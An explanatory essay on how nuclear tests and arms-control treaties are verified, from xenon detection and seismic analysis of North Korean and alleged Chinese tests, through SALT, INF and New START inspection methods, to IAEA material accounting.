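Analysts also have to explain the additional events they detect. *Seismic events found by waveform cross correlation* (2021) applies the method to small events after the tests of 2013 and January 2016. The question in its subtitle is whether these were aftershocks or hidden nuclear tests.

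### Why xenon turned up after some tests and not others

Seismometers could show that North Korea had set off explosions, but not that they were nuclear. There was little doubt about the later tests, because it would be very difficult to pack 10,000 tons of chemical explosive into a mountain. The 2006 test was small enough to leave some doubt.

Proof that an explosion was nuclear has to come from the products of fission. Most of these are solids that stay in the melted rock, but xenon hardly reacts with anything and can seep out through cracks. A monitoring station separates xenon from the air and counts its radioactive decays. Many systems count a decay only if it gives off a beta particle and a gamma ray at the same moment, which removes much of the background.

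Four forms of xenon are useful, and they decay at very different speeds. The last two columns show how much of each remains after the delays of 2006 and 2013.

| Isotope | Half-life | Left after 14 days | Left after 55 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xenon-135 | 9 hours | practically none | practically none |
| Xenon-133m | 2.2 days | 1% | practically none |
| Xenon-133 | 5.2 days | 16% | 0.07% |
| Xenon-131m | 11.9 days | 44% | 4% |

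Because xenon isotopes decay at different speeds, the ratio between two of them can be used to estimate how long ago they were produced. Xenon-133 decays faster than xenon-131m, so the ratio of xenon-131m to xenon-133 doubles about every nine days and grows roughly 60-fold in 55 days. These figures leave out the xenon that decaying iodine continues to produce, which a full calculation includes. Wind does not change the ratio because it dilutes both isotopes equally.

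The ratios can also help to tell a bomb from a reactor. An explosion produces its fission products all at once, whereas a reactor runs for months, so the longer-lived isotopes build up in its fuel while the short-lived ones decay almost as fast as they form. Fresh xenon from an explosion therefore contains relatively more of the short-lived isotopes, though the difference fades as they decay. Factories that make medical isotopes make a bomb harder to identify, because they irradiate uranium for only a few days and release a mixture closer to that of a bomb. They are a major source of the radioactive xenon in the air, and the CTBTO has been running three mobile detectors in Japan to measure the normal background.

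Analysts then work out where the gas came from. They feed past weather data into a computer model and run it backwards from the station to map where the air could have come from at each time. If the map includes a suspected test site, they can run the model forwards from there and check whether the predicted amount and arrival time fit the measurements. The map usually covers a large region, so the method works best alongside seismology, which supplies a precise place and time.

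In 2006 a station at Yellowknife in northern Canada detected xenon-133 about two weeks after North Korea's test, and a wind model showed that a leak from North Korea could explain it. A Swedish team with mobile equipment had already found xenon in South Korea within days of the explosion.

No station detected xenon from the 2009 test, although the explosion was several times larger and more xenon detectors were running. The gas most likely stayed underground. A larger explosion does not necessarily leak more, because it squeezes the surrounding rock, which can close the cracks. North Korea may also have dug deeper or sealed the tunnel better, but nobody outside the country has been able to check.

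The 2013 test also seemed at first to have released no detectable xenon. Then, in April, a station at Takasaki in Japan measured xenon-131m and xenon-133 in a ratio that pointed to fission more than 50 days earlier, which fitted the test 55 days before. Wind modelling showed that the gas could have come from the test site, and a station at Ussuriysk in Russia found smaller amounts. The gas had probably been trapped in the mountain until something released it, perhaps workers reopening a tunnel. If it had stayed there another two months, radioactive decay would have left almost nothing to measure.

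After the 2017 test, South Korean officials found traces of xenon-133 but could not establish where they came from. Only two of the six tests were followed by clear evidence of gas. Detecting xenon can confirm a nuclear test, but its absence is weak evidence that no test took place, because a well-sealed test would also leave none to detect.

### A mountain that moved

Satellites provided another kind of evidence in 2017. A radar satellite sends pulses to the ground and times the echoes. Researchers can measure how far the surface has moved by comparing images from before and after an event. A team led by Teng Wang used images from the German satellite TerraSAR-X and reported in 2018 that the slopes of Mount Mantap, above the tunnels, had shifted outward by up to 3.5 metres and that the ground had sunk by about half a metre.

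The team combined the radar data with seismic records to reconstruct what happened inside the mountain. The explosion pushed the rock outward, part of the damaged rock collapsed about eight minutes later, and the rest slowly compacted. The best fit put the explosion about 450 metres below the summit, with a yield of about 190 kilotons. Knowing the depth helps in estimating the yield because the same explosion produces different seismic waves at different depths. But this was a very large test under a steep mountain, and an explosion a few hundred times smaller may leave nothing a satellite can measure.

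### The tremor of 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that he also accused China of preparing tests with yields of hundreds of tons and of muffling explosions to hide them. American compliance reports had raised concerns about Lop Nur since 2019, but this was the first direct accusation that China had broken its commitments under the treaty. China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and said that Washington wanted a pretext to resume its own tests. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries.

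On 17 February, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave the time of the event as 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time and its magnitude as 2.75. The evidence came from a seismic station in Kazakhstan about 720 kilometres from Lop Nur, according to *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026). The station, which ThePrint identifies as PS23, belongs to the CTBTO's network. Yeaw said there was "very little possibility" that the event was anything but a single explosion, and would not say whether the government had other intelligence.

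On the day of DiNanno's speech, the CTBTO responded to reports of tests in the hundreds of tons by saying that it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at the time alleged. On 17 February the CTBTO (2026) added that its network had registered two very small events, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the 500-ton level, and the CTBTO could not assess their cause with confidence from these data alone. This second statement was weaker than the first, which many readers would have taken as clearing China.

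The two locations the CTBTO published are about 60 kilometres apart. There may have been two separate sources, or the signals may just have been too weak to locate accurately. Neither explanation fits easily with Yeaw's account of a single explosion, though the distance does not rule it out.

NORSAR, a Norwegian research institute that monitors nuclear tests, also found a small signal from the Lop Nur region. Its compressional waves were strong compared with its shear waves, as expected from an explosion. But NORSAR warned that an earthquake can produce the same pattern, particularly when there is only one good station to rely on. An earthquake sends stronger waves in some directions, and a single station samples only one direction. The institute could neither confirm nor refute the American claim. Ben Dando, who heads its seismology and verification work, told Brumfiel that the evidence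 was not "really strong".

Satellite photographs did little to settle the dispute. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, compared commercial images of the site's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020. They saw no significant change, but they had only two images, taken three months apart, of one part of a large site. China could have tested elsewhere, or in that area without leaving visible traces.

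Rodgers and Bermudez also searched public earthquake catalogues and found nothing at the site. The nearest candidate was a magnitude 4.1 event about 200 kilometres away, more than an hour after the alleged test. But public catalogues would probably have missed a magnitude 2.75 tremor. Kitov estimates that even the CTBTO's bulletin is complete for this region only above about magnitude 4.

To search for events below that level, Kitov ran cross-correlation on the network's data for 21 to 23 June 2020, using 76 earlier events as patterns. The program found 30 possible events, 12 of them on 22 June, mostly in places already known for earthquakes or industrial activity. Twenty of the 30 fell between 6:00 and 15:00 Greenwich time, which suggests that many were mining blasts, though the alleged test also falls within those hours. No analyst has confirmed the 30 events, and Kitov does not connect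 any of them with the signal at 9:18. The results do show that small tremors are common in the area and that most never reach the official bulletin.

### How a cavity muffles an explosion

The American accusation depends partly on decoupling, because magnitude 2.75 is very small for a nuclear test. An explosion packed tightly into rock crushes and melts the rock around it and sends out a strong shock. In decoupling, the device is surrounded by a large air-filled space, and much of the energy heats and compresses the air instead (Dengler 2026, *Not My Fault*). The pressure on the walls is then lower and spread over a larger surface, so a weaker wave travels through the rock.

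The 2012 National Academies study of the test ban, which Liang summarises, gives the greatest recorded reduction from decoupling as a factor of 70, achieved in a salt dome. For hard rock, it gives an expected factor of only 20 to 40. Experts disagree about which figure applies to Lop Nur. Rodgers and Bermudez consider the site suitable for decoupling because it lies in a salt lake, while Liang notes that China's past underground tests there were in granite and other rock. The hard-rock figures seem the safer guide, since a salt crust on a dry lake is not the same as a deep body of salt.

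For this event's magnitude of 2.75, the two yield formulas from the 1974 dispute give about 5 tons of TNT with the Semipalatinsk constants and about 36 tons with the Nevada constants. If the explosion was decoupled in rock, the true yield would be 20 to 40 times larger, or about 100 tons to 1.4 kilotons. These figures are rough because both formulas come from much bigger explosions, but they are close to Dando's. He estimated perhaps tens of tons for an ordinary explosion of this magnitude, and hundreds of tons or even a kiloton for a decoupled one.

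All of this assumes that there was an explosion. Decoupling can explain why a real test would produce such a weak signal, but the weakness of the signal is not evidence that a decoupled test took place. If investigators accept any small tremor as a muffled large test, the accused state could never use seismic records to show that it had not tested.

A state that tries this also risks misjudging how much the cavity will muffle the explosion. The National Academies study concluded that this uncertainty would be a difficult technical problem. A test meant to look 40 times smaller might look only 20 times smaller, and the state could not correct that afterwards. Kitov adds that gas may escape through cracks in hard rock even if the seismic signal is hidden. Neither Yeaw's public case nor the CTBTO's statements mention any radioactive gas from June 2020, but given the North Korean tests without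 xenon, that is weak evidence either way.

### Noticing an event and knowing what it was

The network detected the 2020 tremor but did not identify its cause. A station 720 kilometres away recorded it, the data reached Vienna, and the CTBTO could still retrieve them more than five years later. The network might detect even smaller events by matching signals against recordings of past tests. Liang cites a 2020 report by Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which suggested that explosions of a few tons or less could be detectable at known test sites.

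One reason is the number of earthquakes. They become about ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, so if there are 7,500 a year of magnitude 4 or more, there are about 130,000 of magnitude 2.75 or more. If a method of telling explosions from earthquakes were wrong about only one earthquake in a hundred, it would still produce some 1,300 false alarms a year around the world. Analysts can ignore most of them because they are far from any test site, but Lop Nur lies in a region with many earthquakes.

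Larger events are much easier to identify. On 27 February 2022 a tremor of magnitude 4.8 occurred near Lop Nur. Its waves were about 100 times as large as those of the 2020 event, if the two magnitudes are on the same scale, and several stations recorded them well. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake*, compared recordings of the tremor from stations across central Asia with those of earlier events, and found that it resembled past earthquakes more than past nuclear tests. Floyd, the CTBTO's head, was also able to reject claims on social media that two tremors in northern Iran in late 2024 had been secret tests, Rudaw reports.

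North Korea's six tests showed that the monitoring network can detect explosions of under a kiloton, and xenon detections confirmed two of the government's announcements. But because North Korea announced all six tests, nobody had to prove that one had taken place while the government denied it.

In *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, issued on 23 February, Floyd (2026) argued that the negotiators of the 1990s had foreseen this problem. They intended the sensors to be one of four tools, along with voluntary exchanges of information, formal requests for clarification, and on-site inspections. Inspectors could search for radioactive gas and listen for the small aftershocks that follow an explosion. But formal use of these tools has to wait until the treaty enters into force. Floyd said the network could also be made more sensitive, at a cost, and that states could take voluntary steps in the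 meantime.

An inspection would have to come quickly to detect radioactive xenon. More than 170 half-lives of xenon-131m, the longest-lived of the four isotopes, passed between June 2020 and the United States' accusation. Inspectors who went to Lop Nur now would find no xenon from that day, even if there had been a test. They might still find longer-lived residues if they knew where to drill, but the published locations are too vague to guide them.

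### Whether such a small test matters

The gap below 500 tons matters only if a state can gain something important from tests that small. The 2012 National Academies study listed the possible gains by yield. A state could use explosions that barely start a chain reaction to check the safety of its weapons, improve its computer models and confirm some simple designs. Tests below 100 tons could help it develop low-yield fission weapons. Tests between 100 tons and 1 kiloton could let it work on better implosion designs, validate some untested ones and test compact warheads.

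If the event at Lop Nur was an ordinary explosion of tens of tons, China would have learned a modest amount from it, but it could have learned considerably more from a decoupled explosion of several hundred tons, especially as part of a series. The two cases cannot be distinguished from the seismic record, so the event's military importance is uncertain, as is its cause.

China would probably learn more from each test than the United States would, because it has tested far less. Liang and Brumfiel both count 45 known Chinese tests (Rodgers and Bermudez say 64), while the United States has carried out more than 1,000. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, told Brumfiel that China might want low-yield weapons for a limited war, or new warheads for hypersonic missiles. China has also expanded its arsenal from around 200 warheads in 2019 to about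 600, by American estimates, and it can build more of its existing designs without secret tests. That growth probably matters more to the balance between the two countries than anything China could learn from a single small explosion.

Even a real explosion would not prove that China meant to break the ban. Rodgers and Bermudez point out that safety tests, in which designers check that an accident will not set off a warhead, have sometimes gone wrong. One such American test in 1957 unexpectedly produced an explosion equivalent to 500 tons of TNT. They also complain that the treaty contains no agreed definition of a nuclear test. Liang says the negotiators all understood it to ban any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction. Either way, the permitted experiments and the smallest forbidden ones look alike from a distance.

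Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that, if Washington insists on testing, states could compromise by allowing very small tests, perhaps below 500 tons, and letting each other monitor them. This would bring the rule closer to what the network can check, much as the treaty of 1963 and the American proposal of 1960 left out the tests that were hardest to detect. They admit that it would weaken the norm against testing. It would also give up the simplicity of a total ban, under which any proven explosion is a violation, and bring back the arguments over yield that surrounded the 150-kiloton limit.

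The political damage does not depend on the yield. DiNanno mentioned the president's plan to resume testing immediately before accusing China, and China called the accusation an excuse for that plan. Even if the tremor was an earthquake, the fact that nobody can identify it may help to end a testing moratorium that has lasted since the 1990s.

### An experiment in Nevada and talks about visits

On 30 September 2026 the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives in a tunnel at its Nevada site to improve its ability to detect decoupled nuclear tests. According to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026), the team also used radioactive tracers, presumably to study how gas from a hidden test would escape. The agency plans to use the data to check its models and refine its detection software. Rodgers and Bermudez raise the possibility that similar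 experiments between 2021 and 2023 are one reason American officials became much more definite about the 2020 event.

Such work can make identification more reliable, but it will not add a second good recording of the June 2020 event. The Chinese government may also give the results little weight if only American scientists have seen the data. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union dealt with a similar problem by measuring each other's explosions.

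The United States and China may be discussing a smaller step in that direction. In October 2026, CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) relayed a CNN report that the two governments had talked about visiting each other's nuclear facilities, and that China had first raised the idea. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) describes the Trump administration as pushing for the visits. The talks covered American national laboratories and their Chinese equivalents. Rodgers and Bermudez had proposed going further, with visits to the test sites at Lop Nur, in Nevada and on the Russian Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. Laboratory visits could build contacts between the scientists who would one day have to agree on what a signal means, but they would not let anyone see inside the tunnels at Lop Nur.

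## American and Soviet missile limits, 1972 to 2026: counting what satellites can see

The first limits on American and Soviet nuclear forces relied on satellites, which can count missile silos although they cannot see into the tunnels at Lop Nur. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, American officials believed by the late 1960s that satellites and other remote sensors had made Soviet secrecy much less useful. They began to discuss limits that had been unthinkable a decade or two earlier.

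### Launchers instead of warheads

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each side two sites with up to 100 interceptors per site, and a later protocol cut this to one site. The other agreement, SALT I, stopped both sides from starting new silos for intercontinental missiles and capped the launch tubes on their submarines. The United States kept 1,054 land-based launchers and the Soviet Union about 1,600.

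A missile silo is hard to hide during construction. An American Minuteman silo is about 24 metres deep and 7.6 metres wide, and *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) estimates that digging each one removed about 1,100 cubic metres of earth. Submarines are also hard to hide, because they are large and built in a few well-known shipyards. A warhead, however, fits in a lorry, and a missile's nose cone looks the same from above whatever is under it. Negotiators had a military reason for ignoring stored warheads, but they also had no way to count them.

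SALT I therefore left both sides free to put more warheads on each missile, and both did. The American Minuteman III carried three and the Soviet SS-18 up to ten, so a state could multiply its warheads without building new silos.

The two sides tried to deal with this in SALT II, which they signed in 1979. It allowed each side 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, falling to 2,250. No more than 1,200 of these could be launchers of missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Satellites could not show how many warheads a particular missile carried, but radars and ships could track test flights, in which a missile releases its warheads one after another. The treaty therefore used a counting rule: once a side had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every launcher for that type counted towards the 1,200. Satellites then only had to identify the type. The US Senate never ratified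 SALT II, because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but both sides observed it until 1986.

### Keeping the view clear

The phrase "national technical means" first appeared in the ABM Treaty, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. The treaties never defined it. Morić and Korda explain that the lack of a definition protected intelligence sources and left each side unsure how much the other could see.

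Two rules protected these sensors. Neither side could interfere with the other's national technical means, for example by blinding a satellite, and neither could use deliberate concealment to impede verification. The ban on concealment did not require either side to change existing construction practices, so a shipyard that already built submarines under a roof could continue to do so.

The parties took complaints to a standing commission that met in private. In 1973 the Soviet Union objected to shelters that the US Air Force had put over Minuteman silos during construction. The Americans said the shelters kept out the weather, but later made them smaller. The commission had less success with a dispute over telemetry, the radio data a missile sends back during a test flight. SALT II banned encrypting telemetry only where this impeded verification, which left each side to judge what the other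 needed to know. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of breaking the rule.

Critics doubted that remote sensors were enough to verify compliance. The Heritage Foundation judged the verification provisions of SALT II ineffective. Colonel Richard Shearer of the US Air Force also found existing methods inadequate and wanted a new effort to establish on-site inspection. The Soviet Union had always opposed this, so he suggested that the United States might gain by admitting Soviet inspectors without asking for the same in return.

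### Watching a factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Satellites alone could not verify this ban, because many of the missiles travelled on trucks and others could be in storage, where satellite photographs cannot show that a warehouse is empty.

Each side declared how many of these missiles and launchers it had and where they were. Inspectors checked the declarations, watched the destruction of 2,692 missiles by 1991, and returned at short notice to confirm that closed bases had stayed closed. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1991) called on-site inspection and similar measures a regular feature of arms control agreements.

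The hardest problem was that the INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, an intercontinental missile whose first stage looked much the same from outside. The factory at Votkinsk had made the SS-20 and still assembled the SS-25. Up to 30 American inspectors therefore kept a permanent watch at its gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah that had made parts for a banned American missile. Inspectors at Votkinsk could measure any vehicle big enough to hold an SS-20, and they could X-ray part of a missile inside its canister. They could also have canisters opened up to eight times a year.

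Monitoring the factory gate could not detect an SS-20 already in the field. Some former SS-20 bases now housed SS-25s, and an SS-20 might have been hidden in an SS-25 canister. Inspectors checked for this with neutron detectors, as Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Plutonium gives off neutrons, which pass through a canister's walls. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so the two missiles produced different patterns of neutron counts around the canister. The inspectors compared their readings with measurements from known missiles of both types.

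The method worked because it only had to show whether a canister held one warhead or three. A few neutron counts can do that without revealing much about how the warhead works.

### Counting under covers

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 applied inspections to long-range weapons. It limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, and its inspection protocol ran to 74 pages. It allowed 28 inspections a year and permanent monitoring at missile factories. Mayhew and colleagues describe the system as tracking each weapon from the day it entered the accounts until it was destroyed or converted.

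New START, which took effect in 2011, simplified this. The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, considers New START's methods essentially the same as START's. The 2002 Moscow Treaty, which came between the two, had no verification rules of its own.

| | New START rule |
|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 |
| Launchers and bombers, deployed or not | 800 |
| Deployed warheads | 1,550 |
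| Inspections of active bases | up to 10 a year |
| Inspections of other sites, such as storage and closed bases | up to 8 a year |
| Full exchange of data | twice a year |
| Exchange of telemetry | up to 5 launches a year |

The two sides also notified each other when a weapon moved between bases, left the factory or changed status, and every missile and bomber carried a unique identifier. Without identifiers, a state that declared 100 missiles but kept 120 could pass off any missile an inspector saw as one of the declared 100. With identifiers, it would have to leave the extra 20 unmarked or copy numbers from other missiles, and an inspector who found a number at the wrong base would have evidence of cheating.

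Under START, each missile was counted as carrying a fixed number of warheads for its type. Under New START, the parties declared the actual number on each missile, and inspectors checked a sample. The inspectors chose a missile after arriving at the base, and the host exposed its front section, with the warheads under covers. They counted the covered objects and compared the total with the declaration. If the host said one of the objects was not nuclear, the inspectors could test it with a radiation detector.

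Each visit covered the warheads on only one missile, but random checks were much better at detecting large-scale cheating than small-scale cheating. If a state had put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, ten random checks would have a 65% chance of finding at least one of them, and 30 checks over three years would have a 96% chance. If it had done so on only one missile in a hundred, the chance after three years would be 26%. In a force of 400 missiles, that would mean four with extra warheads, which would hardly change the military balance.

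New START still had gaps. The host country had an hour after an inspection was announced to lock down the base, and American inspectors saw that Russia could often drive mobile launchers out in that time. Russian inspectors complained that the rigid covers on the American Trident II could hide more than eight warheads. Each bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry. This counting rule is the main reason the estimates Morić and Korda cite, 1,770 deployed American warheads and 1,718 Russian, exceed the treaty's limit of 1,550.

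### Confirming a warhead without revealing it

Nobody needed to prove that the objects under the covers were warheads, because a dummy declared as a warhead would count towards the state's limit, and the state would gain nothing. Under a treaty that required states to dismantle warheads, a state could gain by handing over dummies and keeping the real ones, so inspectors would have to confirm that each object was genuine.

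A detector good enough to do this may reveal secrets. In July 1989 American scientists measured a nuclear cruise missile on the Soviet cruiser *Slava* with a germanium detector, which separates gamma rays by energy very precisely. They found both plutonium and uranium-235. A full spectrum can also give clues to how much material a warhead contains and what layers surround it. Weapons states keep these details secret from rivals and from countries that might copy the design.

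One answer is an information barrier. The detector takes a full measurement inside a sealed box, a simple computer compares the result with agreed criteria, and the inspectors see only a red or green light. The criteria might be that the object contains plutonium, that the plutonium is weapons-grade, and that there is more than a certain amount of it. The United States, Russia and the IAEA developed such a system between 1996 and 2002. Mayhew and colleagues report that the work covered only plutonium, and that political interest faded before the three had settled how to authenticate the equipment.

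Authentication is difficult because the host fears the box will leak secrets, and the inspectors fear the host has rigged it to show green. The two sides can build several identical boxes, pick one at random to use and let the inspectors take another apart. But any box that has measured a real warhead may hold secret data, so the host will not release it.

A green light also shows only that the object has the agreed features, so a lump of plutonium in a metal case might pass. The alternative is to compare each object with a template, a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. Physicists at Princeton proposed a way to do this in which the secret data never exist in readable form. Neutrons pass through the object and leave marks on a set of detectors behind it. Before the test, the host secretly loads each detector with enough marks that a genuine warhead would bring the count to a fixed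 total.

Suppose every detector should reach a total of 5,000, and one of them would register 3,000 neutrons behind a genuine warhead. The host loads that detector with 2,000 beforehand. If the object matches, all the detectors end up at about 5,000, so the inspectors learn nothing about the design. Random variation is about the square root of the total, or 71. An object that lets through 3,400 neutrons at that spot gives 5,400, which is too far above 5,000 to be chance. The host cannot cheat by loading false values if the inspectors decide at random which set of detectors goes behind the template and which goes behind the object under test.

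In 2016 the Princeton group reported that the principle worked on patterns of steel and aluminium cubes. Britain and Norway practised the procedures around an inspection between 2007 and 2015. In a 2009 exercise Norway played the nuclear power, and a cobalt source stood in for the plutonium. These trials show that the methods can work in a laboratory and that inspectors can follow the steps, but not that a weapons state would let such a machine near its own warheads. No treaty has used one. The template method also depends on the first warhead being real. Inspectors might pick it at random from a deployed missile, since a state is unlikely to arm its own force with dummies.

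### A radar and a cruise missile

Baker found no known major failures in the INF, START and New START systems, which detected the few known attempts at serious violations. This record can include only discovered violations, and two well-known cases show that discovery could be slow and did not come from inspectors.

The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outward, because a large radar in the interior could help guide a nationwide missile defence. In 1983 American satellites found one under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing across Soviet territory. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space. The United States declared it a violation, and in 1987 a group of American congressmen visited the site. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted in 1989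 that the radar broke the treaty, and the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle it. Construction was well advanced when the satellites found the radar, but the warning was still early enough, because a radar is of little use to a missile defence without a large force of interceptors, which would have taken years more to build.

The other case was the 9M729, a Russian ground-launched cruise missile. The INF Treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, so American intelligence had to detect the missile without them. In 2018 Dan Coats, the American director of national intelligence, said Russia had first flown the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for weapons meant for ships, and had then flown the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Each test could look legal on its own, but together they indicated a banned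 weapon. A satellite photograph would not have helped much, because it cannot show a missile's range.

The United States raised the matter privately in 2013 and publicly in 2014. Russia at first denied the missile existed, and later said its range was 480 kilometres. It also accused the United States of breaking the treaty with missile-defence launchers in Romania that could fire cruise missiles. NATO allies endorsed the American finding in December 2018, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019.

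Mayhew and colleagues conclude that states should raise such concerns early and in private, before they become fixed public positions. That is reasonable advice and fits the dispute over the silo shelters, but more than a year of private complaints about the 9M729 had produced only denials. American intelligence had identified the missile, but the United States still had no means of making Russia give it up.

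### How New START ended

The two sides stopped New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In August 2022, six months after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused to let American inspectors back. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, complaining that the Americans wanted to defeat Russia and "keep trying to get to our nuclear facilities". The United States then withheld its own data and notifications. Both governments said they would stay within the numerical limits.

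For a while satellites again provided much of the monitoring, as they had in the 1970s. In January 2025 the US State Department concluded "with high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the limits. Morić and Korda take this as evidence that remote monitoring can detect major violations for at least two years after inspections stop. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because there was no known large violation on which to test the monitoring.

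In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year. President Trump turned this down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), and his secretary of state called for a new era of arms control that included China. New START expired on 5 February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. When the six months were up, a source told Kommersant that there was no dialogue (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

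Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they announced no plans for arms control talks. China, with a much smaller arsenal, has little reason to want limits. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) reports that it has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000.

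Without a treaty, both countries could add hundreds of warheads to missiles they already have. Satellites are worst at detecting this kind of growth because it needs no new silos.

### Inspecting from orbit

In November 2025, the Federation of American Scientists published a proposal by Morić and Korda for this situation. They assume that Russia will not accept inspectors soon, and suggest that each side instead help the other's satellites observe its weapons, an approach they call "cooperative technical means". A state would have to display its weapons to those satellites, whereas the old rules required it not to block their view.

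The two countries would go back to New START's limits and exchange data again. One side would choose a silo and a time, and the other would open the silo door as a satellite passed over. Mobile launchers and bombers would carry painted codes large enough to read from space. To check warheads, the inspected side would take off a missile's nose cone and leave the warheads in view, or the parties could agree to count a fixed number for each missile. These checks would disturb a base less than a visit does, so the countries could carry out more of them each year.

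The best widely sold satellite images show details of about 30 centimetres, which is enough to see into an open silo but perhaps not to tell whether it holds a missile. American military satellites can do better. A photograph from one of them, which Trump posted in 2019, showed details of 10 centimetres or less. Loading a large Russian missile takes about 12 hours, so a state could try to do it between satellite passes. Radar satellites would help to detect this because they work at night and through cloud.

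Morić and Korda propose monitoring the roads to sites where warheads are stored. Radar images taken before and after a vehicle passes, like those that showed Mount Mantap's movement, can also reveal the ground it disturbed. The host could cover the access roads with compacted sand or lay metal chains across them, so that any lorry would leave a trace. It could also block the bunker entrances with concrete blocks that only heavy machinery could move.

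They concede that satellites could not tell a real warhead from a decoy, and that a state might move a few weapons unnoticed. They expect that satellites would at first be less likely than inspectors to detect violations, though they think the gap would narrow as analysts learned each base's routine. So when they claim the scheme could match New START's transparency, they are expressing a hope about its later years.

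The older objections to SALT II also apply to the plan, though less strongly to a scheme in which the host opens its silos. SIPRI noted in 1985 that many states disliked depending on satellites that only the richest could afford. Commercial images partly address that objection and would let a government publish its evidence without exposing its own satellites.

Russia's objection may be harder to overcome. According to research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, summarised in the online security journal War on the Rocks, arms control is rare because of the transparency-security trade-off. Moscow had already opposed test ban inspections for this reason. Keeping inspectors out removes only part of the risk. Mobile launchers survive because an enemy does not know where they are, and a code that can be read from space would help it learn how they move. Morić and Korda propose simpler markings that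 crews could remove or cover when a launcher goes on patrol. This would protect the launcher, but the other side could not count it until it returned.

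## Iraq, 1981 to 2003: inspectors who checked the declared sites

IAEA inspectors start with a state's declaration of its nuclear material and look for errors in it, much as New START inspectors did with declarations of weapons. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state without nuclear weapons declares all its nuclear material and the plants that hold it. Iraq passed these checks in the 1980s while it was building an enrichment plant it had not declared. By 2003 Iraq no longer had a weapons programme. Inspectors had found no sign of one, but the United States dismissed their findings and invaded.

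### Balancing the books

*Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) compares material accounting to an audit. A plant's operator takes the stock at the start of a period, adds what came in and subtracts what went out. Any gap between this figure and the amount measured at the end is "material unaccounted for".

Inspectors can't repeat every measurement, so they check items at random. Suppose a store has 200 cans, each holding 1 kg of plutonium, and the state has emptied eight of them, which gives it one significant quantity. Inspectors who check 50 cans have about a 90% chance of picking at least one of the empty ones. But the state could instead take 40 grams from every can, which also adds up to 8 kg and takes much more precise measurements to detect.

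Seals and cameras let inspectors keep track of nuclear material between visits. If the seal on a tank is intact, inspectors do not need to measure the contents again. Cameras can record anyone moving spent fuel out of a storage pool. But a reprocessing plant has too many pipes, valves and pumps for seals and cameras to cover them all.

The IAEA's advisers recommended a 90 to 95% chance of detecting the loss of one significant quantity, with a false alarm rate below 5%. For separated plutonium, the agency also wants to detect a sudden loss within a month. Large plants cannot meet these goals by accounting alone. If a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Lyman (2005) points out in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* that the 8 kg inspectors are looking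 for is only 0.1% of the year's total.

The loss that inspectors could reliably detect is larger still. If 80 kg is the standard deviation, keeping false alarms to 5% means ignoring any gap below about 132 kg (1.645 standard deviations). A real loss would have to be twice that, about 263 kg, to trigger an alarm 95% of the time. In 1990, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated a similar figure, 246 kg, for the Rokkasho plant in Japan. If someone took 8 kg over the year, the chance of an alarm would be about 6%, compared with 5% if nobody took anything.

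Accounting for the material more often would let inspectors detect smaller losses. The same plant handles about 154 kg in a week, and by the same calculation inspectors could reliably detect a sudden loss of about 5 kg. But measuring all the material in a large plant takes about a week, so frequent checks have to rely on rougher estimates of what is still in the pipes.

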